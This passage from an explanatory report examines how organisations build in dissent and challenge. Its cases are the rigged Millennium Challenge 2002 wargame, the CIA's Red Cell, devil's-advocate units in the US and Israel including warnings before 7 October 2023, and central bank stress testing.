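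Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, gives the fullest account in *Millennium Challenge*. Van Riper already distrusted the command. In an exercise the year before, the controllers, who act as referees, had told him that the American side had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, even though the American commander did not know where they were. When Van Riper complained, the command promised him an honest game next time.

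Early in the 2002 game, the American "blue" side sent Van Riper's "red" side an ultimatum whose terms included surrender. He expected an attack and struck first, with missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. The strike sank nineteen American ships, including an aircraft carrier, and he estimated that it took five or ten minutes.

Van Riper described what followed in a memo to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Nate Jones, whose article ran in The Spokesman-Review, requested the memo in 2013 and received a partly declassified copy in 2024. The memo is one side's account, but it quotes the controllers' own messages at length.

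The controllers first changed the losses. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage to each ship, but the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they chose the numbers to leave blue just enough ships to continue. They had one technical excuse, a fault in the simulation that had stopped blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, blue's losses fell by only one ship.

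From the start, red could not begin major attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning, because blue lacked the staff for round-the-clock operations. The controllers revised the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July, when they let blue start fights on land but allowed red only to defend itself. Van Riper thought the changes confused people and sometimes favoured blue, but did little harm to the test in themselves.

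Van Riper considered the loss of his command much more serious. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to his chief of staff. One order was for red units to switch on their air-defence radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". According to Zenko, the controllers also forbade red to fire on blue's transport aircraft, and Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise. He stayed as an adviser while the controllers scripted more of the exercise. On 5 August they had red surrender two of four disputed islands because blue could not muster enough force to take all four. When blue's sensors failed to find the red commander, the controllers scripted his position every day until his planned death on 9 August.

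Van Riper concluded that the command could present the event only as a training exercise, but its officials announced that the game had validated every major concept. Although he went on saying what he believed, the red team lost its independence when the organisers took it away from him, and its remaining moves helped to produce the result they wanted.

War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, by Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, suggests how this could happen. Anderson had played on the red side, and Dilegge belonged to a Pentagon red team that supported the game. They wrote that the people who had developed the concepts oversaw the red and blue sides and the controllers, and ran the analysis. Independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller tests, and the command had replaced those analysts with its own. It had also ignored the results of a rehearsal in which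 Van Riper led the enemy.

### The organisers' defence

Kernan defended refloating the simulated fleet by saying that real troops were waiting. Paratroopers and marines had left their normal training to take part, and they were available for only 36 hours. If the fleet had stayed sunk, they would have had no landing to practise, and Congress expected one. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. He also argued that the exercise was not about winning or losing.

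He gave a similar reason for forbidding chemical weapons during the airborne landing. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* quotes a 2002 interview in which he said that his forces would have waited for the chemicals to clear in a real war, but did not have time in the exercise. But the exercise director had told Van Riper that using such weapons did not fit the character he was playing. Van Riper replied in the memo that his assigned character would use them if blue invaded.

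The 36-hour window is a good reason to refloat the ships, since the troops would have learned nothing from waiting on a runway. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) doubted that many of the 13,500 participants were live troops, because most of a force that size could easily be headquarters staff. Even a small landing would still have needed a fleet. But the window does not explain why the controllers were still scripting the red commander's movements a week later, or why the command claimed that the concepts had passed.

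Restarting a game doesn't have to spoil it if the analysts keep the first result. Anderson and Dilegge wrote in War on the Rocks that the controllers promised to keep it but did not. The command's 752-page final report did eventually describe how red had surprised blue. According to Zenko, it also conceded that the organisers had constrained red's play "to the point where the end state was scripted". By then, officials had already told the press that nobody had rigged the game.

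There was a precedent in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, when umpires cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Defense Science Board called Millennium Challenge "more demonstration than experiment". It also reported that the command's representatives wanted red teams involved earlier, before anyone had committed large sums, and therefore careers, to an idea.

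Yet some people did learn from the red team. The blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, admitted that Van Riper had sunk his navy, and blue used the lesson to fend off later attacks. Bell estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams of his own. Van Riper gave six copies of his memo to senior officers and heard nothing back. An email he sent to colleagues then leaked to the *Army Times*, which made his views public. The Board counted leaks among the causes of failure because they destroy trust, but Van Riper had already tried the confidential route and received no answer.

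### A unit that gave up on verdicts

The CIA's Red Cell avoided the argument over who had won by not claiming to be right. According to an account reprinted on the blog Isegoria, George Tenet, the agency's director, called two senior colleagues to his office around midnight on 12 September 2001. He feared more attacks and wanted a group of contrarians. He instructed them, "Tell me things others don't," and told them to make senior officials uncomfortable. The unit began work the next morning.

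Tenet's staff chose people for their creativity. None was an expert on terrorism and only one specialised in the Middle East, on the theory that experts know a subject too well to see it differently. But Carmen Medina, a senior analyst, thought the early team was too male and too white to understand how people in developing countries saw things. The team wrote three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". Before the attacks, according to the agency's inspector general, the analysis group in its counterterrorism centre had produced only one piece of this kind, and its analysts said they had no time for more.

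The CIA stamped its Red Cell memos differently from its ordinary assessments so that readers would know they were meant to provoke thought. The memos had to be plausible and interesting, but they didn't have to be defensible as the agency's best judgement, as official assessments do. Their authors could therefore explore ideas they thought were probably false, and colleagues who disagreed had less reason to block a memo.

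The drawback was that nobody had to act on the memos. Philip Mudd, who helped to run analysis in the counterterrorism centre, did not object to them but always wanted to ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" Richard Haass, a senior State Department official when the unit began, raised a related objection in another Council on Foreign Relations conversation with Zenko. He argued that once a group calls itself a red team, people can dismiss it as a bunch of gadflies. Zenko thought that the unit had great traction in the intelligence agencies, but accepted that readers get used to it. The CIA responded by timing the memos to the president's schedule, so that a strange idea about a country might reach him shortly before he dealt with that country.

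It is hard to find a decision that the unit changed. Two of its memos from 2010 are public, one on keeping West European support for the war in Afghanistan and the other on what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. A teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations lists the unit's analyses before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a success. But the analyses did not stop the raid, and its success does not show that they improved it. The unit probably met Tenet's aim of making officials uncomfortable, but nobody has published evidence that the discomfort led to better policy.

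The Red Cell later covered most regions and subjects. It was still operating in 2021, but its status in late 2026 is unclear. Robert Ovelmen, who became the unit's co-chief just after the 2001 attacks, co-wrote The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), an article on lessons from the unit. In November, the French newsletter Intelligence Online reported in *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) that the CIA's current director was strengthening operations at the expense of analysis. That makes conditions hard for a small group of analysts, but it is not evidence that the unit has closed.

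### What three cases can support

All three teams started with a powerful sponsor. Foster found the money for the submarine programme, Kernan picked Van Riper himself, and Tenet gave the Red Cell its name. High-level backing is not enough, since Van Riper had it and lost his command within a week. The sponsors differed in what they stood to lose. A weakness in the submarines was useful news to the people who paid for the search. Kernan led the command that had developed the ideas under test, and he could overrule the referees. Tenet risked little, because a Red Cell memo didn't require anyone to change course.

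This suggests that a red team should answer to someone who can order changes and who will not be worse off if the team is right. The failure of the aviation agency's team fits this rule, since the people who received its reports could not, or would not, make airlines pay for a fix. The Red Cell is a weak test of the rule because its job was to make people think.

Three cases cannot establish such a rule. The submarine team had generous funding, an uncontested mission and questions that an experiment could settle, and any of these might explain its success just as well as its sponsor's incentives do. The Board chose the programme partly because it had lasted so long. It did not look for teams that followed the same seven principles and closed anyway, and nobody knows how many there were. Millennium Challenge is famous because someone leaked it, and similar games may have gone wrong without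 being leaked, or gone well.

The Defense Science Board itself thought that an organisation's culture would affect red teams much more than any attempt to institutionalise them or put someone in charge. If so, leaders who already want criticism may be the ones who agree to a separate budget and an outside official, rather than those arrangements making leaders listen. An organisation that does not want criticism could copy all of the submarine programme's rules and still find a reason to overturn results it dislikes.

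## Does appointing someone to disagree improve decisions?

Appointing a devil's advocate is the cheapest way for an organisation to build disagreement into its work, because it can take just one person, while a red team needs staff, time and a plan to attack. Israel and the United States both considered the idea after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, created a permanent unit to argue against the directorate's own assessments. American officials studied a similar arrangement for more than a year but never set it up.

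Israel already had dissenters in 1973. *Between Two Failures*, Bar-Joseph's Hebrew comparison of the surprises of 1973 and 2023, describes several branch heads in Aman who read the Egyptian build-up as preparation for war. Albert Sudai, who ran the political section of the Egyptian desk, spent the last week before the war trying to convince people at every meeting he could get to. Both his superior and Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases. Zeira told the cabinet that he did not expect war and did not mention the disagreement.

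A unit that could send its own papers to decision makers was a sensible response to that failure. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to Yossi Kuperwasser, in *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, its founders wanted it to check the quality of Aman's research and present the opposite assessment, mainly on the danger of war. Kuperwasser once headed Aman's research division, whose work the unit was meant to challenge.

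A Hollywood film later turned the idea into a "tenth man" law, under which someone must disagree whenever everyone else agrees. The real work is looser, according to Maarachot's *Devil's Advocate*, a 2023 history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza. They had access to internal Aman documents, some still secret, according to Michael's (2023) review of the book, *Intelligence Supervision*. They argue against judging the unit by how often it has been right, because if a handful of people regularly made better assessments than the research division, Aman should replace the division with them. They also quote Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who recalled that the unit was much better at analysis than at persuasion.

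### A proposal nobody adopted

William Colby became Director of Central Intelligence, the head of the CIA and coordinator of the other American intelligence agencies, a month before the 1973 war began. Two days before the attack, the agencies had jointly called a major war unlikely in the immediate future. Later that October, Colby wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, "Somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge".

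Colby's staff began experimenting almost at once. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, his deputy for coordinating the agencies, had someone play devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists, and the staff had run three such trials by November. Graham also told the division that reviewed finished intelligence to design a permanent arrangement. Its staff completed their proposal that November, basing it mainly on interviews with current and former managers of analysts. Most of these managers, whose work an advocate would attack, disliked the idea.

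Some objected that role-play produces bad arguments, because an advocate whom everyone knows is acting drifts towards increasingly extreme positions. Others thought readers would find the result useless. One senior officer asked what a policymaker could do with a second opinion that the analysts had no reason to believe, except worry about it. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, expected the practice to confuse people. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that assuming they always are shows a "disquieting lack of confidence" in the analysts.

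Most of the managers preferred to rely on the ordinary process to challenge judgements, with drafters, branch chiefs and colleagues in other agencies questioning each one. But that process had just failed, and Graham's staff pointed out that it had also grown weaker. A board of senior officials used to probe every national estimate, with one or more members acting in practice as devil's advocate, but the board no longer existed.

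The proposal listed many arrangements, including an occasional volunteer, a panel of three or four eminent people, and a new office as large as Carver's. The staff noticed that the options least likely to have a real impact were generally those "most acceptable to the producing managers". Something similar may have happened in Israel. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, explains that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure, wanted to limit Aman to military questions, give the prime minister an intelligence adviser from outside the army, and build up rival analysts in the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Most of these changes did not last because Aman resisted them and politicians did not want the prime minister to gain so much control over intelligence, but the small unit inside Aman, which took no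 power from anyone, survived.

Richard Shryock, who led the American review division, had a better answer to the worry about confusing policymakers. He thought the advocate should remind the analysts of what they might have overlooked or suppressed, and need not give policymakers a rival paper. The right person would not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current reporting, since the value lay in seeing the problem differently.

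In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise to Colby. Carver would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate when a paper was unusually important, its judgements were clearly controversial, or a mistake could do serious harm. The third condition was the useful one, because few people in Washington had disputed the view that Egypt would not attack. But Carver, who would decide when to appoint an advocate, had just written a memo mocking the idea. No record of a decision by Colby has come to light. In 1982 a review panel was still recommending a trial on one or two subjects, and the CIA created its Red Cell only after the attacks of September 2001.

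### When the dissenters come from one side

The best-known American attempt to organise disagreement began outside the intelligence agencies, at a time of political pressure against détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. The CIA director, William Colby, put it off. The board asked again in the spring of 1976, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

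Bush and a committee of the board then chose three groups, each known as Team B, to compete with the analysts who were updating the annual estimate. Two of the groups, on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, worked constructively with the analysts and attracted no publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was also supposed to study a military question, but it took up Soviet objectives in general and produced a long polemic against the analysts, which someone promptly leaked. Critics of détente angered Bush by using the report, and many intelligence officers still remember the exercise as a classic case of politicised intelligence.

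The members of Pipes's group believed what they argued, so they were not devil's advocates in the strict sense. The group failed because the people who chose its members already suspected the agencies were too complacent about Moscow. But the same people chose the other two groups, which did useful work on narrow technical questions that evidence could help settle. In 2005 the commission that examined the American intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons said contrarian groups should be "licensed to be troublesome". It added that they must not simply take a harder line than the analysts, which it considered the flaw in Team B.

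### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists can test the American managers' complaint about play-acting. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave small groups of business students a strategy problem and told them how to discuss it. Some groups talked until they reached a consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members attack the recommendations of the rest, or dialectical inquiry, in which they build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Both of these methods produced better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group, more willing to keep working with it and readier to accept its decision, so a manager who judged the methods by how the meeting felt would choose consensus.

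*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. It found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Both papers, however, compare appointed advocates with having no organised opposition, not with a colleague who really disagrees.

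In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that heard a sincere dissenter with groups that heard someone assigned to argue the same minority view. Some groups did not know the assigned advocate's real opinion, some knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, and some knew that the advocate agreed with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than the assigned advocate did in any of these conditions. This is surprising in the last condition, where the advocate believed the argument and the group knew it. Being assigned the role seems to weaken a dissenter's effect even when the dissenter is sincere.

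Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey's *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002) found a similar result with people closer to real decision makers. The study put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone already favoured the same option, in others one member actually preferred a different one, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

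These experiments suggest that an appointed dissenter is better than none but worse than someone who actually disagrees. They involve groups of strangers or near-strangers who meet briefly, with little at stake, and must produce an answer together. The others have to respond to an advocate who is in the room, whereas a general can ignore a dissenting note.

Intelligence agencies also teach methods that make analysts challenge their own thinking. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, an American study of the October 2023 surprise attack on Israel, Hanauer and Connell (2024) think such methods would have helped Israeli analysts. They cite a RAND finding that reports written using these methods covered a broader range of possible outcomes. But a broader report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

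The best-studied of these methods is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists rival explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. On a probability problem, the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the method or not, and found only mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour a preferred explanation. Analysts also skipped some of its steps. Aman used the method occasionally. According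 to Kuperwasser, its analysts considered a broad ground attack from Gaza and ruled it out.

### Four warnings in September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In 2018 and 2022 Israeli intelligence had obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a mass attack, which Israelis called Jericho Wall. But the leaders of Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, believed that Hamas wanted quiet and that Israel's strength deterred it.

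The head of *Ipcha Mistabra* challenged the belief four times in the weeks before the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The article relayed a January 2024 report by Israel's Channel 12 on a letter the unnamed officer had written on 3 December. He sent notes to senior decision makers in the army and government on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual strategic assessment on the 26th and at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence the next day, but the assessment did not change.

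His argument was mainly about motive. He argued that Hamas could see that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and that its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery, so it would soon "launch a confrontation with Israel". In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he did not mention Jericho Wall or the drills that soldiers were watching across the fence.

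A confrontation could mean anything from rocket fire to an invasion. Hanauer and Connell cite a Channel 12 headline in which the officer recalls imagining "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". He seems to have been right about what Hamas wanted and roughly when it would act, but there is no sign he foresaw an assault by thousands of people. A warning of raids could still have saved many lives. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, later said that with one hour's notice he would have had his troops equipped, the roads closed and the local security squads on alert.

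This account rests almost entirely on a letter that an officer wrote after the disaster, when he had an interest in showing that he had given warning. Two of the warnings were written and had many readers, so an official inquiry could check them. Kuperwasser, writing more than a year after the broadcast, did not know whether the unit had dissented on Gaza, and added that if it had, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph contradicts the officer, writing that, to the best of public knowledge, nobody of middle or senior rank challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred, though Bar-Joseph may not have counted an officer whose job was to disagree.

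The army published part of its inquiry in February 2025. According to Roll, the investigators concluded that the belief in deterrence had kept officers from reading the signs of an attack correctly. Bar-Joseph quotes their verdict that Aman's research culture lacked criticism, doubt and argument. Neither Roll nor Bar-Joseph reports any finding about the unit, so the inquiry supports the claim that the assessment did not change but doesn't show who tried to change it. The government had not set up a national commission of inquiry when Roll wrote in June 2025.

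### Why the dissent carried so little weight

By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a small number of reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell, though they doubt that any amount of staff would have persuaded the leadership. *How Did War Warning Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?*, by Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eran, argues that over several decades Aman also gradually stopped organising its work around warning of war, the unit's original subject.

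Kuperwasser's main explanation is that the unit's role led listeners to understand that it did not necessarily believe the opposite assessment, so they paid less attention to it. Nemeth's experiment would predict this reaction, which is not entirely irrational. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the official view is wrong 5% of the time. An advocate dissents every time it is wrong, but also 90% of the times it is right. Hearing that advocate dissent should raise a listener's estimate that the official view is wrong only from 5% to about 5.5%. A colleague who dissents in 60% of the cases where the view is wrong and 10% of those where it is right should raise the estimate to 24%. The advocate's reasons may still be excellent, but the listener has to read them, because the disagreement alone carries almost no information.

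Commanders also did not go to the unit when they had their own doubts. About two weeks before the attack, according to Kuperwasser, General Yaron Finkelman, who led the army's Southern Command, asked Aman to look again at its assessment of Hamas. Aman gave the job to the head of the Palestinian desk in the research division, who saw no reason to change the assessment. In effect, Aman asked the person mainly responsible for the assessment to play devil's advocate against it while the unit was circulating its notes.

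But the weakness of an assigned role cannot be the whole explanation, because officers also dismissed people who plainly meant what they said. A sergeant known as V, from the army's eavesdropping unit, emailed senior officers that Hamas had rehearsed Jericho Wall and could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel answered that it "sounds imaginary to me". The young women who watched the border cameras reported men with maps digging near the fence. A senior commander told one of them that she was talking nonsense and threatened her with a court martial if she continued. Hanauer and Connell, who collected these cases from press reports, conclude that leaders received the warnings but were unwilling to be persuaded.

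Having a senior official give the warning helped less than one might expect. Ynet reports that on 24 July 2023 Ronen Bar, head of the domestic security service Shin Bet, personally gave the prime minister "a warning of war", but could not give a date. Bar argued that Israel's enemies saw a country weakened by its political quarrels. He did not single out Gaza, and his own service was as unprepared on 7 October as the army was.

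### Nobody had to answer

After 1973 Aman also created a tool for sincere dissenters. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, had warned of the Egyptian attack, and his superiors had ignored him. Aman therefore required any analyst who disagreed with its assessment to circulate a formal paper titled "A Different Opinion". Kuperwasser knows of no such paper before October 2023. Sergeant V wrote to a limited list of people, and he thinks a formal paper would have reached senior officers and obliged them to respond. Nobody can test that now, but neither the unit's notes nor the sergeant's emails obliged their readers to reply.

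Believing the warning is also only part of the listener's task. At 3:20 on the morning of the October 7 attack, an aide telephoned the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, to say that Hamas fighters had activated Israeli SIM cards, but that intelligence officials unanimously expected nothing unusual. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026), which draws on people who know the army's unpublished investigations, reports that Halevi then wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page. He went on to list a landing from the sea and a raid through a tunnel, but not a mass invasion.

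The most powerful officer in the army acted as his own devil's advocate, and it made little difference. He asked for reinforcements at the beach and the tunnel, but no ground force went to the tunnel. He and other commanders also told people to keep a low profile, so that Hamas would not discover how Israel had learned about the SIM cards.

Kuperwasser suggests that analysts could have expressed doubt more usefully that night by estimating a 30% chance that the signs meant a limited ground attack and, if they did, a 70% chance that it was not imminent. That leaves a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of an attack within hours. Officials would have had to decide whether they could accept a 9% risk of a raid on border villages, instead of arguing about whether Hamas was deterred. Agreeing on a trigger in advance could have settled whether that risk was acceptable.

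Israeli leaders have since used the unit's name for a different purpose. According to Israel National News' *Israel bombs Iran*, which relays another Channel 12 report, Aman formed a covert team called *Hipcha Mistabra* after political leaders told the army in November 2024 to prepare an attack on Iran. By January the team was warning that Iran had begun work on the last stage of a nuclear weapon, and the research division was issuing its own warning. The team may well have been right, but its warning agreed with the analysts and supported the leaders' plans, so it doesn't show whether anyone listens to dissent.

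On this evidence, the American managers were right that an assigned dissenter is a poor imitation of a real one, but that was not the main reason for the failure in 2023. Israeli officers heard assigned dissent, sincere dissent and the doubts of their own commander, the chief of staff, and they still did not move enough troops. Nobody has published a count of the unit's dissents since the 1970s and the share that proved right, so a commander cannot know whether the notes of September 2023 deserved more attention than the hundreds of others he must have received.

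## How do central banks plan for financial crises that have not happened?

A bank cannot ignore a bad result in an American stress test, because the result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. This gives central bank planners a means of enforcement that horizon scanners and devil's advocates lack. An Israeli commander, for example, could ignore a dissenting note. Most central bank planners are economists and supervisors who work in departments for financial stability or bank supervision, rather than at a "tail-risk desk", and answer to committees with legal powers.

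The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has twelve voting members: six Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five outsiders. The committee's main legal duty is to identify, monitor and reduce risks to the financial system as a whole, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including growth and jobs. Twice a year it must publish a report that also covers how well its earlier actions worked. British horizon scanners, by contrast, had only Jon Day's promise of a light annual review.

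In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to stress-test the largest banks every year, and the Fed's Board of Governors votes on the rules and scenarios. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) must monitor its members' economies and warn them of danger, but it cannot force a rich country to heed its warnings.

### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

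A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer loans at less than their full value. A hypothetical bank with £14bn of capital has £150bn of loans and a trading business, which together count as £100bn after weighting, so its capital ratio is 14%.

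Supervisors first write a scenario. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property loses 39% of its value. The supervisors or the bank then estimate how much of each kind of loan would go bad, based largely on how borrowers behaved in past downturns, and subtract what the bank would earn over the same period from the losses.

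| Invented bank | Amount lent | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | £80bn | 2% | £1.6bn |
| Business loans | £60bn | 7% | £4.2bn |
| Credit cards | £10bn | 20% | £2.0bn |
| Trading | | | £1.2bn |
| Total losses | | | £9.0bn |
| Income before losses | | | £4.0bn |
| **Net loss** | | | **£5.0bn** |

The bank ends the scenario with £9bn of capital, or 9% of its risk-weighted assets. If the pass mark is 7%, it passes with £2bn to spare. A bank that started with £11bn would have ended at 6% and would need to raise another £1bn. The example keeps risk-weighted assets fixed, which overstates the bank's capital ratio, because borrowers look riskier in a recession. If risk-weighted assets rose to £110bn, the ratio would drop to 8.2%.

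The result also affects how much capital a passing bank must hold. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* gives the American requirement as a 4.5% minimum, plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5% and a surcharge for the most important banks. The buffer depends mainly on how far the bank's ratio fell in the test. A five-point fall means a 5% buffer, so the invented bank would have to hold 9.5% before any surcharge. The idea is that a bank starting the scenario with exactly 9.5% would finish it at the 4.5% minimum.

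If a milder scenario had produced a fall of only three points, the requirement would be 7.5%, and the bank could pay its shareholders £2bn more without breaching it. Each extra point therefore reduces what this bank can pay out by £1bn, and the effect is larger for the largest American banks, which are many times its size.

### The crisis the IMF was not looking for

After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF launched the Vulnerability Exercise, a regular team effort to find countries at risk. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany and Wagner, 2011) reports that the exercise left out advanced economies, even though members of the IMF's own board had called for their inclusion. It therefore did not cover the United States, where the 2008 crisis began.

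Lamdany and Wagner led a team from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which does not answer to the IMF's management. The team examined whether IMF staff had spotted, between 2004 and 2007, the weaknesses that led to the crash, and found few clear warnings. In its reviews of the United States and Britain, the IMF had largely endorsed the practices that later caused trouble. The team did not criticise the staff for failing to predict the crash or its timing.

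The IMF's economists feared that large trade imbalances would end in a sudden fall of the dollar, which was not the crisis that came. The evaluators thought staff were right to raise this risk, but that concentrating on it led them to ignore evidence of other risks. Schelling's phrase about Pearl Harbor, "a poverty of expectations," also fits this case.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed much of the failure on groupthink. The staff were a close-knit group of macroeconomists, most of whom believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble. They were also uncomfortable contradicting the central banks of rich countries, which had better data and many well-qualified economists. The evaluators called this "perhaps a case of intellectual capture".

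Incentives also discouraged dissent. Several senior IMF staff thought that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Some expected management to side with a government if they clashed with it. Governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace a member of the team reviewing their country, and staff across the organisation knew of these cases.

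The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* had warned of several of the risks, but in general terms and alongside an optimistic outlook. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that deal with individual countries said they seldom or never used the report.

Before the 2008 crisis, the IMF was already running stress tests on national banking systems. The tests typically left out sudden losses of funding and second-round effects, such as one bank's forced sales cutting the value of what other banks own, and both did great damage in 2008. Some officials and staff thought the tests may have bred complacency because nobody explained these limits, so a reassuring stress test can leave an institution worse off than no test.

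The evaluators relied heavily on interviews and surveys after the crisis, when staff had reason to remember being silenced, and they admitted that their ranking of the causes was subjective. Their strongest evidence is the exclusion of the advanced economies, which does not depend on anyone's memory.

### The test that calmed a panic

At the end of 2008 the 19 largest American banks all met the legal minimum for capital, most of them comfortably, so investors could not tell from the official ratios which banks were in danger. In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and other supervisors began testing all 19 at once. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, called the exercise unprecedented in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a speech he gave shortly after the results.

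*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) sets out the method and results. Supervisors gave the banks one scenario that followed the consensus forecast and a worse one, along with a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan. For credit cards in the worse scenario, the range was 18% to 20% over two years. The banks estimated their losses, and supervisors checked these estimates against independent benchmarks before settling on their own figures.

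In the worse scenario the 19 banks would lose $599bn over two years. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a larger share than American banks lost in the worst two years of the 1930s. To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with at least 6% on a broad measure of capital and 4% on a narrower one that counts only ordinary shareholders' money. Nine banks already had enough. The other ten were $185bn short at the end of 2008, almost entirely on the narrower measure, but asset sales, restructuring and better earnings had since cut the gap to $74.6bn.

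Supervisors then published each bank's result, which they normally kept secret. The ten banks had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. A bank that could not find private investors could apply to the Treasury for capital. On 9 November the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that the ten had added more than $77bn and credited the published results with helping to restore confidence.

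The claim is plausible, but it comes from the test's organiser, and the Treasury's offer may have mattered as much as the information. The government already held $216bn of preferred shares in these banks. If supervisors had announced a $75bn shortfall with nobody ready to cover it, depositors and lenders might have run. The test also came when nobody needed persuading that a banking crisis could happen, whereas supervisors who run similar tests in calm years face banks and politicians who have begun to forget that it can.

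### How a test goes soft

A stress test can become less useful as its scenario becomes familiar. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, the level it reached in the United States in October 2009, so the imagined crisis looks much like the last real one. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but the test would probably have missed its problem because the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 had rates falling.

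In 2025 the Bank of England chose a different kind of shock, combining a severe cut in global supply with a deep recession, rising inflation and rising interest rates (*Financial Stability Report*, 2025). In the test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, and none had to raise capital. Less than three months after the results, conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil stayed near $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. British banks kept lending. The episode shows that the Bank had picked a relevant danger, but the shock was much milder than the scenario, so it is weak evidence of whether a ratio of 11% would have been enough.

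Banks can also learn to predict stress test results. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found an almost perfect correlation between the 2013 and 2014 projected losses of banks that took part in both years. This might mean only that the banks had not changed much, but a bank that can forecast its result can also move into assets whose losses the model underestimates. In *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one Federal Reserve official concedes that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets. The same official also asked for exploratory scenarios.

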